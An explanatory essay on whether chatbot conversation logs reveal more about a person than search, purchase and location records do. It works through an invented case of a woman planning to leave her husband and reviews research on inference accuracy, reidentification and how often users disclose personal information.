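# What chatbot conversations reveal about a person compared with searches, purchases and location records

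## What is being compared, and what would a difference in kind be?

People who use digital services leave records, or data trails. Search engines keep queries, shops and card companies keep purchases, and phone networks and apps keep locations. Since about 2023, many people have also left long written exchanges with chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that answer in ordinary prose. A conversation log is the stored messages between one person and a chatbot, with their dates and any attached files. Privacy scholars disagree about whether a conversation log reveals something new about a person's mind, or only more of what the older trails already revealed.

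### One person in four records

Carla, an invented example, is a 43-year-old bookkeeper who is thinking about leaving her husband and has told nobody she knows. She appears in chatbot, search, purchase and location records.

| Record | What it holds | Carla's entries | What else could explain them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searches | Typed queries, times, links opened | "divorce lawyer free consultation" at 1:12 a.m.; "rent two bedroom flat" | A friend's divorce |
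| Purchases | Item or merchant, price, date | A prepaid phone; a lockable document box | A phone for her son; a tidy-up |
| Locations | Coordinates and times | Forty minutes at an address with a law firm; two weekends at her sister's | The dentist upstairs; a sister who is ill |
| Conversations | Messages, replies, times, files | She means to leave in June, after her son's exams; she is afraid of how her husband will react; she has put £3,000 aside; a joint bank statement is attached | A short story; a quarrel she will have forgotten by Friday |

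Her searches, purchases and movements are each weak evidence alone but much stronger together. An observer with two months of all three would probably guess that a separation was coming, but would have little evidence of the date, the reason for that date, or the fact that her husband does not know.

The conversation log also contains more than the words Carla typed. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of chatbot memory (the notes a chatbot keeps about a user for later conversations), used ChatGPT histories that users had requested under European data protection law and then donated. Those files held the users' messages, the replies, the time of each message and the model that answered, along with lists of shared conversations and of replies the user had rated. The legal scholar Theodore Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, adds uploaded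 images, voice recordings, device identifiers, rough location, memory notes and the warning flags that safety software attaches. A chatbot company may therefore also hold a limited record of where a user has been.

### What Carla gave, what companies recorded, what others worked out

The World Economic Forum's *Personal Data* (2011) sorted personal data into three kinds by origin. Volunteered data is what people create and explicitly share, such as a social network profile. Observed data is a record of what they do, such as location data from a mobile phone. Inferred data, such as a credit score, comes from analysing the other two.

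Carla's movements and purchases are observed data. Her searches don't fit the scheme well, because she chose the words to find a web page rather than to inform anybody. Her messages to the chatbot are mostly volunteered, since she explained her situation to get advice. The times she wrote them are observed, and a memory note such as "user is anxious about money" may be inferred. A disclosure is a fact she states about herself in a message, and an inference is a conclusion she didn't state but somebody drew from her data.

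The things an observer might want to learn about her also fall into several kinds. A trait is a lasting feature of a person, such as extraversion. A state is a passing condition, such as panic, grief or a suicidal crisis. An intention is something a person means to do but has not yet done. A vulnerability is any trait, state or circumstance that makes a person easier to hurt or exploit. Carla is cautious by temperament, frightened on some nights, resolved to leave in June, and dependent on her husband's income.

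These go out of date at different speeds. A two-year-old record may still describe Carla's temperament well, but her panic may be over by morning, and the plan for June lapses once she acts on it or drops it. Much of the older research looked for stable attributes. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, a 2018 review of automated inference from online traces, recorded the categories that each study used. Its examples for family relationships are divorced, married and single, so Carla would count as married until her marriage ended.

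### Three ways to score a prediction

Studies of what a record reveals mostly report one of three numbers, and they are easy to misread.

Correlation suits quantities, such as a personality score or an age. For example, five people might have true extraversion scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a program working from their data might guess 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5. Both lists average 3. To calculate the correlation, we multiply each person's true distance from 3 by the guessed distance from 3, then add the results: 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 8. Perfect guesses would have given 10, so the correlation is 8/10, or 0.8. Guesses unrelated to the truth would score around 0.

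Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, tried to predict the characteristics of some 58,000 American volunteers from their Facebook Likes, the clicks by which users approve of a page, a band or a brand. For openness to experience, a personality trait, predicted and measured scores correlated at 0.43, close to the 0.50 correlation between people's own scores when they take the same questionnaire twice. For satisfaction with life, the correlation was only 0.17. Kosinski and colleagues suggest this is because answers about satisfaction shift with mood, while Likes build up over a long period and so may capture only long-term happiness. If so, Likes are better suited to predicting lasting traits than temporary states.

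The area under the curve, or AUC, suits yes-or-no questions. Google's guidance for developers explains it as the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Say a program gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two people who are about to separate, and scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three people who are not. Of the six possible pairs with one person from each group, the program gives the higher score to the person about to separate in five, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

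Kosinski and colleagues report that their model told gay men from straight men in 88% of cases. Those cases are pairs of this kind, so the figure doesn't mean that 88% of the men it picked out as gay were gay. The two measures differ most when the trait being predicted is rare. Suppose 100 people out of 10,000 plan to leave a spouse this month, and a program flags 80 of them along with a fifth of everybody else. Its AUC is a respectable 0.80, but about 96% of its 2,060 flags are wrong.

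F1 deals with that problem by combining two rates. Precision is the share of flagged people who were flagged correctly, and recall is the share of the people the program was looking for that it found. Suppose a program flags eight people as about to separate, six of them are, and it misses another six. Its precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and its recall is 6/12 = 0.50. F1 is twice the product of the two rates divided by their sum, which here is 2 × 0.75 × 0.50 / 1.25 = 0.60. F1 is low if either rate is low, even when the other is high. A program with perfect precision and a recall of 0.10 has a plain average of 0.55 but an F1 of 0.18.

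When there are several groups, researchers often average the groups' F1 scores, weighted by group size, which can hide a failure in a small group. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) removed the messages in which ChatGPT users stated their demographics. They then had Llama 3.3, an openly available model now well behind the best, guess the users' gender from the remaining messages. The weighted F1 was 0.76, but recall for women was 0.50, meaning the model missed half of them.

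### Four things "reveals more" can mean

Someone who claims that conversations reveal more than searches may be making any of four claims.

One possible difference is that the chatbot log contains facts that no other record gives. Carla's reason for waiting until June would be an example, if none of her searches, purchases or location records give any hint of it. Another possible difference is accuracy, since two records may both support a guess about Carla's age or politics, but the guess from one may be right more often.

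A third claim is that an observer needs less data or less work to reach the same conclusion. Zaman and Garimella measured something close to this. They gave the model increasing shares of each person's history and recorded the smallest share after which its guess was right and stayed right. The median was 5%, the smallest share they tried, for gender and 70% for age bracket. The approach is sound, but a percentage is an awkward unit because 5% of a history might be one message or five hundred.

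The remaining claim is that chatbot conversations are more direct evidence. Inferring a divorce from Carla's late-night search relies on a generalisation, something like "people who type such words at one in the morning are often thinking of leaving". To draw the same conclusion from her message to the chatbot, we need only assume that she is sincere. The inference from her search fails if she is an exception to the generalisation, whereas her disclosure to the chatbot misleads if she is joking, exaggerating or writing fiction.

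The philosopher Mortimer Adler, in *Intellect* (2020 reprint), distinguishes differences in degree from differences in kind. Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it, as with a longer and a shorter runway. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as a triangle has angles and a circle has none. By this test, accuracy and economy are differences in degree, however large. New facts would be a difference in kind, provided they are missing from the other trails and not just hard to extract from them.

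It is harder to say whether directness is a difference in kind or in degree. A direct statement is a different kind of evidence from a statistical clue. But people can type whole sentences into a search box, and someone in Carla's position might well type "I want to leave my husband but I have no money." Chatbot users also often type just three words. So when whole records are compared, searches and conversations may both contain direct statements, with many more in conversations. That would be a difference in degree, and we would have to count the statements to know how large it is.

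Adler calls a difference in kind superficial when an underlying difference of degree produces it. Ice, water and steam look like different kinds of thing, but they differ in how fast their molecules move. A superficial difference can still be important, since people can walk on ice but not on water. Likewise, if working out someone's plans from their data once took an investigator a week and now takes a jealous husband a minute, the reduction in time and effort alone has changed who can do it.

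### Christakis's five differences, and the reply

Christakis, who compared the policies of five chatbot companies, holds that chatbots differ from search engines in kind. He grants a good deal first. Both services process what people type on remote servers, keep it, use it to improve the product and may use it for advertising, and European data protection law covers both. He then lists five differences:

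- Depth and coherence: queries are short and disconnected, whereas a conversation builds up a story over many turns and sometimes many sessions.
- The interface: a search engine presents itself as a tool, while a chatbot feels like a sympathetic adviser and so invites people to confide.
- Retention and reuse: the company keeps a rich account of someone's feelings and decisions instead of a string of keywords, and can put it to more uses.
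- Training: companies train later models on conversations by default, and a model might reproduce a user's ideas for somebody else.
- Human review: an employee who reads a query sees a topic, while one who reads a conversation may see illness, family conflict and debt together.

Only the first of these, depth of disclosure, is directly about what the record reveals. The interface would explain why people disclose more, if they do. Retention and human review are worse for chatbots mainly because the stored text is richer, which repeats the claim about depth. The training risk does seem new in kind, but it concerns what companies do with the text. An observer who obtained Carla's log would learn the same things from it whether or not anyone had trained a model on it. The number of items on the list matters little, because on Adler's account a single property that one thing has and the other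 lacks is enough for a difference in kind, and further ones only make us surer. Christakis himself ranks depth of disclosure as the most important of the five in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, a shorter piece for privacy professionals.

His illustration sets a search for "symptoms headache nausea" beside a message from a man who has had both for three weeks, is terrified, cannot yet afford a specialist, and has not told his wife because her mother is ill. The comparison is slightly unfair because it matches one query against one long message. Several weeks of the same man's searches might well include how long he has had the symptoms, the price of a neurologist and his mother-in-law's diagnosis. They would be much less likely to show that he is hiding his symptoms from his wife, since people have a reason to explain a secret like that when they ask for advice but seldom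 have a reason to search for it.

The opposing view, that people already confess to search engines, is older than chatbots. In *Ubiquitous Surveillance and Security* (2017), the security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote that people are more intimate with a search engine than with friends, lovers or family, and that a search history reveals more than a diary. He also thought the distinction between the content of communications and the data about them "largely illusionary", since all of it is data about us. Seth Stephens-Davidowitz, a former Google data scientist, told Big Think that people find something cathartic in telling Google what they tell nobody else. On this view, Carla had already confessed, in fragments, before she opened a chatbot. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, makes a similar legal argument. It treats search prompts as private content, like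 letters and emails, and argues that the constitutional principle protecting chatbot logs is "old and clear".

Some of the disagreement arises because the two sides are measuring different things. The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports experts' view that the risk of giving data to technology companies is roughly what it always was, because the same employees, agencies, lawyers and criminals might get at it. It also reports that people who type complete thoughts into a chatbot reveal their intentions far more explicitly. Both can be true, because the data may reveal more even if the same people could get at it.

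The different kinds of records are also merging. Christakis notes that ChatGPT now searches the web and that Google has built conversational answers into search. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* describes an optional OpenAI feature, Computer History, that lets ChatGPT keep a record of the apps and websites a person uses. In the future, someone like Carla may have her searches, browsing history and chatbot conversations in one account, so it is more useful to compare kinds of content than companies.

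### The marginal harm question

Suppose that Carla's husband, his lawyer or a data broker (a company that collects and sells personal data, usually without dealing with the people concerned) already holds her searches, purchases and movements. The marginal harm of her conversation log is the harm that follows if they also get the log, minus the harm that would have happened without it. This could be small if her husband had already guessed everything that matters, even though the log is the most intimate of the four records. But a log that repeats most of what he knew could still add a lot of harm if it gave him one fact he lacked, such as the date or the hidden £3,000. How much does the conversation add for people whom companies already track this closely?

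## What do searches, purchases and locations already reveal?

Most of the main studies of what searches, purchases and location records reveal date from 2013 to 2021, before chatbots became popular, and their methods now look simple. Researchers turned each person's record into a list of numbers, such as calls per day or the share of spending that went on travel. A program then learned which numbers went along with a known answer, such as a diagnosis or a questionnaire score. No language model read the records. Newer methods could probably learn more from the same data, although some of the early accuracy scores came from small samples and were inflated.

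### Searches before an illness

The search engine Bing records each browser's queries and clicks, with their times. Paparrizos, White and Horvitz (2016) used these records in *Screening for Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma using Signals from Web Search Logs* to see whether searches about symptoms could reveal pancreatic cancer before a doctor found it. Doctors usually find the disease late, and about three quarters of patients die within a year of diagnosis.

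The researchers had no medical records, so they looked for people who had typed a first-person statement such as "just diagnosed with pancreatic cancer". Of about 480,000 people who had searched for the disease, 3,203 had typed such a statement, and 1,072 of those had searched for a symptom beforehand. The comparison group was about three million people who had searched for symptoms such as indigestion or itchy skin but never for the cancer. The researchers then trained a program to tell the two groups apart by their earlier searches, leaving out the ill group's searches from the week before the statement.

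The program's AUC was 0.90, but with so rare a disease the false alarms matter more. Their number depends on how high a score has to be before it triggers an alarm. Multiplying out the published rates gives these choices:

| Share of the comparison group flagged | Ill searchers found, out of 1,072 | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 52 | 30 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 89 | 303 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 185 | 3,025 |
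| 1 in 100 | 391 | 30,250 |

At the strictest setting, most alarms are right, but the program misses 95% of the ill searchers. At the loosest of the four, it finds more than a third of them, but about 99% of its alarms are wrong. A search company that wanted to warn its users would probably choose a strict setting. An insurer trying to avoid expensive customers might accept a loose one, since the harm from false alarms would fall on the people it wrongly turned away.

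Much of the useful information came from combinations of searches over several months. A search for back pain was evidence against the disease, presumably because back pain usually has some other cause, but back pain followed by yellow skin or eyes was evidence for it. The searchers may not have noticed any pattern. For 337 ill searchers with long enough histories, the AUC was still 0.83 when the program used no searches from the 21 weeks before the statement.

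The main weakness is that nobody confirmed the diagnoses. More than 40% of the ill group searched for treatments in the weeks after their statement, against 0.5% of the comparison group at any time, so most of the statements were probably about real cases. But Bing's identifier belonged to a machine, not a person, so on a shared computer the symptoms might have been the wife's and the diagnosis the husband's. A 2025 literature review, *Harnessing Internet Search Data as a Potential Tool for Medical Diagnosis*, still cites the study's detection rates of 5 to 15% for this cancer.

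*Utilizing Machine Learning on Internet Search Activity to Support the Diagnostic Process* (Birnbaum, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) used confirmed diagnoses but covered far fewer people. Forty-two patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 74 healthy volunteers, all aged 15 to 35, downloaded and shared their Google search histories. A program analyzed each patient's searches from the four weeks before their first psychiatric admission, and each volunteer's from four weeks picked at random. It counted words in 51 categories, such as anger and health, and measured the length and frequency of searches at each hour of the day.

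The program had an AUC of 0.74. It correctly flagged 48% of the patients and wrongly flagged 14% of the volunteers. At those rates, if one person in 100 were developing psychosis, about 97% of its flags would be wrong. This estimate is optimistic, because the researchers had excluded volunteers with significant psychiatric symptoms. In a real population, the program would also have to distinguish psychosis from depression, insomnia and the effects of having a new baby.

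The patients searched less than the volunteers and used fewer words. The strongest clue was shorter searches in the early morning, so an observer could have learned something about their health without reading any query that mentioned it. The researchers also tried to predict relapses in 38 of the patients. Two programs tied for the best AUC, 0.71, but one identified 26% of the periods before a relapse and the other 53%. A 2024 review, *Psychotic relapse prediction via biomarker monitoring*, judged the results somewhat predictive but not strongly so, which seems right.

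### The pregnant teenager, and what spending really predicts

The best-known claim about purchases is that the American retailer Target worked out that a teenager was pregnant before her father knew. Charles Duhigg told the story in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2012. A Target statistician had studied the purchases of women on the store's baby registry and picked out about 25 products, including unscented lotion and mineral supplements, which he used together to give each shopper a pregnancy score. A man near Minneapolis complained to his local store that his daughter, who was still at school, was getting coupons for baby clothes. A few days later he apologised, having learned that she was pregnant. Kosinski and colleagues cite Target's program, but not the anecdote, as an example of what shopping records can reveal.

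The anecdote is weak evidence. Duhigg named neither the father nor the store manager, and Target told him that his account contained errors but would not say which. Even if the story is true, one correct prediction doesn't show that Target's pregnancy score was accurate. The economist Tim Harford pointed out in the *Financial Times* in 2014 that we never hear about the women who received the same coupons and weren't pregnant. A shop that sent baby coupons to every woman under forty would also reach some whose fathers didn't know they were pregnant. Predicting pregnancy from purchases is still plausible, since pregnancy changes what many people buy in similar ways and at similar times. But without the score's error rate, nobody outside Target can say how accurate its predictions were.

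Personality is harder to predict from purchases, and here the error rates are public. In *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred from Spending?*, Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire (2019) analysed a year of bank and credit card records, about two million transactions, from 2,193 users of a British money management app. They calculated the share of each person's spending in each of 279 categories, such as supermarkets or insurance, and grouped shops that tended to appear together. The users also completed a questionnaire on the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists usually use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

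Big Five scores predicted from spending correlated with measured scores at 0.15 on average. Squaring that figure shows that the predictions accounted for about 2% of the differences between people. Predictions were better for narrower traits more closely connected to money. The correlation for materialism was 0.33, and materialistic people spent relatively more on jewellery and less on donations. People who said they were good at resisting temptation paid less in bank charges. Across all seven traits in the study, the average correlation was 0.19 for predictions from spending, compared with 0.11 for predictions from age and gender alone.

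Some of this weakness comes from the questionnaire, which had only two questions for each of the Big Five and one for self-control. The spending records also mix in other people, since a parent's card pays for the children's shoes and the whole family's groceries. Some spending, such as a gas bill, gives most people little room to express a trait like extraversion. Gladstone and colleagues suggest a further explanation, based on a distinction psychologists make between "identity claims", by which people deliberately show others who they are, and "behavioral residues", the traces people leave without meaning to. A Facebook profile consists mostly of identity claims and a bank statement mostly of behavioral residues, so the profile may better match what people say about themselves in a questionnaire. This is a reasonable guess, but the comparison was between separate studies with different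 people and questionnaires.

Spending records are probably more useful for guessing at someone's circumstances. *Money Walks*, a 2015 study, used about 387,000 card transactions by 10,000 customers of a large financial institution. It measured how widely people spread their transactions, how much they kept to their favourite places and how regular they were, using when and where they paid but not what they bought. Several of these measures were associated with overspending, late payment and financial trouble. The bank already knew which customers paid late, but the finding suggests that someone who has only the times and places of payments could guess better than chance who is short of money.

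### Phones, movements and depression

In *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones* (Stachl, Au and colleagues, 2020), 624 volunteers ran an app on their Android phones for 30 days. The app logged about 25 million events, including calls, locations, photos, songs and the battery level, but not the content of calls or messages. The volunteers also took a 300-question personality test, which is far more reliable than the short one in the spending study.

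Predicted and measured scores for extraversion had a correlation of 0.37, and the best predictors were calls, especially at night. Conscientious people started and stopped using their phones earlier in the day. People who scored high on love of order tended to unplug their phones with more charge left. The program could not predict agreeableness, and it could predict only two of the narrower traits that make up emotional stability.

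Of the kinds of behaviour the researchers logged, communication was the most useful for predicting personality and movement was the least. On average, movement data made the predictions very slightly worse. But personality is an odd test of how much location reveals, because a location record shows directly where someone sleeps, works and worships. The sample was also narrow. The average age was under 24, and more than nine in ten participants had finished the most academic kind of secondary school, so they may not have differed much in where they went.

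Location records identified depression more accurately in a sample of people with similar lives than in a more varied one. People with depression tend to move about less and stay at home more, and many small studies, mostly of students, had found that a phone's GPS record could identify them. In *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well*, Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021) first ran a study of this kind on 57 students at one campus and got an AUC of 0.82 for telling students with at least mild depression from the rest. They then applied the same procedure to 5,262 people from across the United States who used MindDoc, a mood-tracking app. The AUC fell to 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 they got from demographic facts such as age and education.

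Training a separate model for each group, such as young women or people in cities, gave an average AUC of 0.52, and the model for the best group reached only 0.65. Grouping people by how they moved didn't help, and neither did keeping only the people with the most GPS records.

A likely reason is that the same movements mean different things in different lives. Students on one campus have similar timetables, so one who stays in her room for three days stands out, whereas a retired man who stays home that long may be content. With only 57 students, some of the original score may also have been luck. The larger test was hard, though, because everybody in it had chosen to install a mood-tracking app, and the program had to separate people with no symptoms from a group that included many with mild ones.

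Comparing people with their own past may work better than comparing them with each other. A 2026 systematic review, *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions*, describes a study of stable outpatients whose depression worsened as they spent more time at home, while manic symptoms were associated with more movement. Some of the patients used the app irregularly. In *Personalized mood prediction from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, Balliu, Douglas and colleagues (2024) fitted models to individuals, which requires each person to rate their own mood first. Clinics can ask their patients for these ratings, but a data broker who holds only a person's location records has no mood ratings to calibrate a model against.

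### Facebook Likes

The strongest figures for what ordinary online behaviour reveals come from Facebook, and we shouldn't assume that a shop or a bank can learn as much as Facebook could. People often quote these figures as if they applied to every kind of record. Kosinski and colleagues encouraged this by arguing that Likes resemble search queries, browsing histories and card purchases, so similar predictions should be possible from those too. The later spending study partly tested that argument, and its predictions of personality were considerably worse than those from Likes.

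The researchers made a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, and put a 1 wherever a user had liked something. They compressed the columns into 100 numbers, each representing Likes that tended to occur together, and used these to predict facts about each user. The model could tell which user was which in 95% of random pairs of one African American and one white user, 93% of pairs of a man and a woman, and 85% of pairs of a Democrat and a Republican. Predicted and actual ages had a correlation of 0.75.

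Few of these predictions depended on people openly stating the trait. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on weaker but more popular clues, such as liking Britney Spears. Avoiding obvious pages would therefore have protected people very little. The model was noticeably less accurate at predicting whether someone was single or in a relationship, which the researchers put down to relationships changing. The volunteers' average age was under 26, and some of the facts used to check the predictions came from their own profiles.

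*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared how well a program using Facebook Likes and users' Facebook friends judged the users' personalities. The program's judgments correlated at 0.56 with the users' own questionnaire scores, and the friends' at 0.49. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, only a spouse came close to the program.

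This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the program had learned from many other users how Likes correlate with questionnaire answers, while each friend had only their own impression and no practice at the task. Friends also know many things that no personality questionnaire covers, such as why someone has been crying all week. But the program's judgments were also better than the friends' at predicting outcomes beyond the questionnaire, such as substance use and physical health.

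Later work suggests that single studies can overstate the accuracy of these methods, though not by much. *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018) pooled the existing studies and found correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. Accuracy improved when researchers combined several kinds of footprint and added demographic data. A second meta-analysis, by Marengo and Montag (2020), found an average correlation of about 0.3, according to *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*.

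Income is about as predictable as personality. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) used Likes and status updates to predict the incomes of 2,623 Americans, and its predictions correlated with actual income at up to 0.43. Including demographic facts such as age and education raised the correlation to at most 0.49. Adding the Facebook data to these facts explained another 6 to 16 percentage points of the variation in income.

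### Why four points identify a person

Several of these datasets had no names in them, but removing names protects people less than one might expect. For their 2013 paper *Unique in the Crowd*, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and three colleagues examined 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people. The records gave only the hour and the nearest antenna, but four such points, picked at random from a person's record, were enough to single out 95% of the people, and two were enough for more than half.

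To see why, imagine that Carla's husband gets a file like this. He knows that she was near her office at ten on one Monday, at the school at six on a Thursday, and at her sister's on two Saturdays. Suppose each point fits one person in 500. If people moved independently of each other, all four would fit one person in 500 × 500 × 500 × 500, or 62.5 billion, so in a file of 1.5 million people he could be nearly certain that Carla was the only match. In fact, neighbours often work in the same district and families travel together, which is why some people in the study shared their four points with somebody else.

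Blurring location data protects people only modestly. De Montjoye and his colleagues found that uniqueness fell roughly with the tenth root of the resolution, so making the places or times ten times coarser reduces the share of people whose records are unique by only about a fifth.

De Montjoye and other colleagues repeated the exercise in 2015 with three months of credit card records from 1.1 million people. Knowing only the shop and day of four purchases was enough to single out 90% of them. Knowing the rough price as well raised the risk of reidentification by 22% on average. A person's purchase record can include far more than four purchases. *Linking Shopping Transaction Data into the Avon Longitudinal Study*, a 2026 paper on shopping records from participants in a British health study, reports that participants had bought about 2,700 items on average, with a minimum of two.

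Naming the owner of a record takes more than singling the record out. An observer has to get the four points from somewhere else and have some reason to think the person is in the file. That makes it hard for a stranger to name everyone in a dataset, but easy for a husband, an employer or a colleague to find one person they already know. Once Carla's husband has found her row, he can also see that she spent forty minutes at the law firm. Search logs can be even easier to trace to a person, because people search for their own names and towns, as AOL's 2006 release of its users' queries showed.

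### Lasting facts, common events and private reasons

Search, purchase and location data are best at revealing lasting facts that many people share, such as age, gender and ethnic origin. Habits hardly need predicting, because purchase and location records show them directly. The data can also reveal some events and illnesses, when these change many people's behaviour in similar ways. Pregnancy is probably one example, and the Bing study suggests that pancreatic cancer is another, at least for a small share of patients.

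These records reveal passing states much less reliably than lasting traits. Satisfaction with life was among the hardest things to predict from Likes, and GPS records were almost useless for identifying depressed people in a mixed population. Part of the difficulty is that researchers can ask someone's age once and use the answer for a year's worth of data, but have to ask about their mood again and again. Better methods may make these predictions more accurate, particularly for people who have already rated their moods for weeks.

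Reasons are even harder to infer, and more data from other people may not help much. All these programs learned from people whose answers the researchers already had, which works for anything common enough to have thousands of examples. Separation is common, so a program might well learn to predict that Carla is about to leave her husband. But few other people are waiting for a son's exams to finish in June, so a program that looks for patterns across people has too few examples to learn that from. A human investigator, or a language model reading her records, might guess it if she had looked up the exam timetable, but they might equally guess that she was waiting for a lease to end or a bonus to arrive.

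## What do people tell chatbots, and do chatbots draw it out?

If Carla had typed her reason for waiting until June into a chatbot, an observer wouldn't have to guess it. Researchers have estimated how often people type such personal things by studying several large collections of real conversations. Their figures range from about 2% to more than 70%, mostly because they counted different things.

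### A third of messages, mostly about work and habits

The most useful count comes from the ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella collected in February 2026 from paid crowdworkers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Before removing anything, they ran all 1,242,109 messages through Llama 3.3, which found personal information in 34.5% of them and sorted those messages into 20 categories. The table below shows half of the categories, and its last column is the product of the published shares.

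| Category | Share of messages with personal information | Share of all messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job and education | 25.1% | 8.7% |
| Lifestyle and habits | 18.7% | 6.5% |
| Mental state, personality, mood | 11.6% | 4.0% |
| Location and movements | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Money | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| Family and relationships | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Physical health | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| Age | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Mental health | 1.4% | 0.5% |
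| Sexual orientation | 0.1% | 0.04% |

People seldom stated their age and hardly ever their sexual orientation, two of the facts that Kosinski and colleagues predicted from Likes. Much of what people did disclose, such as where they work or how often they go running, is also plain from a bank statement or a phone's location record. The third row stands out because it includes passing states, which the older records reveal worst. About one message in 25 was mainly about the writer's mental state, personality or mood. Because this category also includes lasting personality, we can't tell how many of those messages described a passing state.

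Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, used a model to look for health information in 179,057 conversations from what appear to be the same donors. The model found some in 21.31% of the conversations, and 94% of the 200 decisions they checked by hand were right. Most of the disclosures were mundane. Of the conversations with health information, about 40% mainly disclosed the person's age, sex or job, given to frame a health question, and another quarter mainly disclosed diet, exercise or sleep. But 8%, or roughly 3,100 conversations, concerned stigmatised matters such as mental illness, sexually transmitted infections or drug use. That averages about three for each of the 1,057 donors, although a few people probably account for many of them.

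Disclosures also seem to come in bunches. The median donor's first disclosure came 14% of the way through their history, which is about 60 messages into a history of median length (427 messages, according to Zaman and Hoque). If people disclosed something in one message out of three, at random, most would do so within their first two or three messages. So either some people disclose far more than others, or people go for long stretches without disclosing anything and then disclose a lot in one conversation. Donors disclosed about as often later on, since the first half of a history contained 52% of the donor's disclosures on average. Somebody who got hold of one random week of a person's log might therefore find anything from no disclosures to a great many.

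### Conversations that strangers could read

Earlier evidence came from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023. Its creators offered a free chatbot, with no account required, to anyone who agreed to share what they typed. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) ran a commercial program that detects identifying details on 5,000 of the English conversations. The program found such details in over 70%.

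This number is less alarming than it looks, because most of the details were names of people and organisations, often in stories, where a character's name isn't a disclosure. The program also sometimes mistook computer code for web addresses. But it missed things that matter more, such as a user's question about how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk, because they didn't identify anybody. Mireshghallah and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 look for sensitive topics, such as drug use and sexual preferences, and it found them in almost 15% of the conversations. About half of translation requests contained identifying details, presumably because people paste in whole letters.

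For *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues collected conversations in August 2025 from ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot that users had shared by link and search engines had then listed. They analysed 100,342 and found private information in 8.1%. About three quarters of the disclosures were low-risk, and locations were by far the most common kind. They call 8.1% a lower bound because people had thought these conversations fit to share. They also left out religion, politics and sexual orientation, which they considered too hard to judge reliably.

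In the longest conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that people may forget about privacy as a conversation deepens. That may be so, but someone drafting a job application would also tend to add their name and address when the text is nearly finished. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know whether people also disclose feelings late in a conversation.

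### Why OpenAI's figures look so small

Judging by OpenAI's own data, confiding is a minor use of ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used software to sort a representative sample of conversations by topic. The sample contained 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80%. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9% of messages, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. A *Harvard Business Review* article earlier ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of these tools, but it relied on posts in online forums, where people are more likely to write about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than one that fixed a spreadsheet.

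The 1.9% doesn't contradict the 34.5%, because a message's topic is different from what it discloses. Asking for help with a letter telling a landlord that the rent will be late is a writing request, but it also reveals money trouble. Carla might ask how to open a bank account in her own name, which would count as practical guidance. The share of personal use also depends on how messages are categorized. The same researchers also sorted messages by purpose, and BGR's *What Do People Use ChatGPT For?* gives 11% for "Expressing", which covers personal reflection, exploration and play.

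Practical advice is now the largest category of ChatGPT requests, at 28.1% (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). If people say more about their circumstances when they want advice than when they want an email polished, disclosure may be growing even though few people use ChatGPT as a confidant.

Whether a study counts messages, conversations or users affects its result even more than the label does. Suppose 100 people each send 100 messages in a month, in 20 conversations of five messages. Twenty of them each have one conversation about whether to leave their partner, and mention it in two messages. Then 20% of users disclose a possible separation, in 1% of all conversations and 0.4% of all messages. The share of messages is the best guide to what the chatbot mostly does, but the share of users best shows how many people have something in their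 log that a partner could use against them.

In the donated histories, physical and mental health were the main subject of 1.8% of messages, but 21% of conversations contained health information. Part of the gap arises because Zaman and Hoque defined health information more broadly, including diet and exercise. The rest arises because conversations averaged about six user messages, and a conversation counted if any one of them contained health information.

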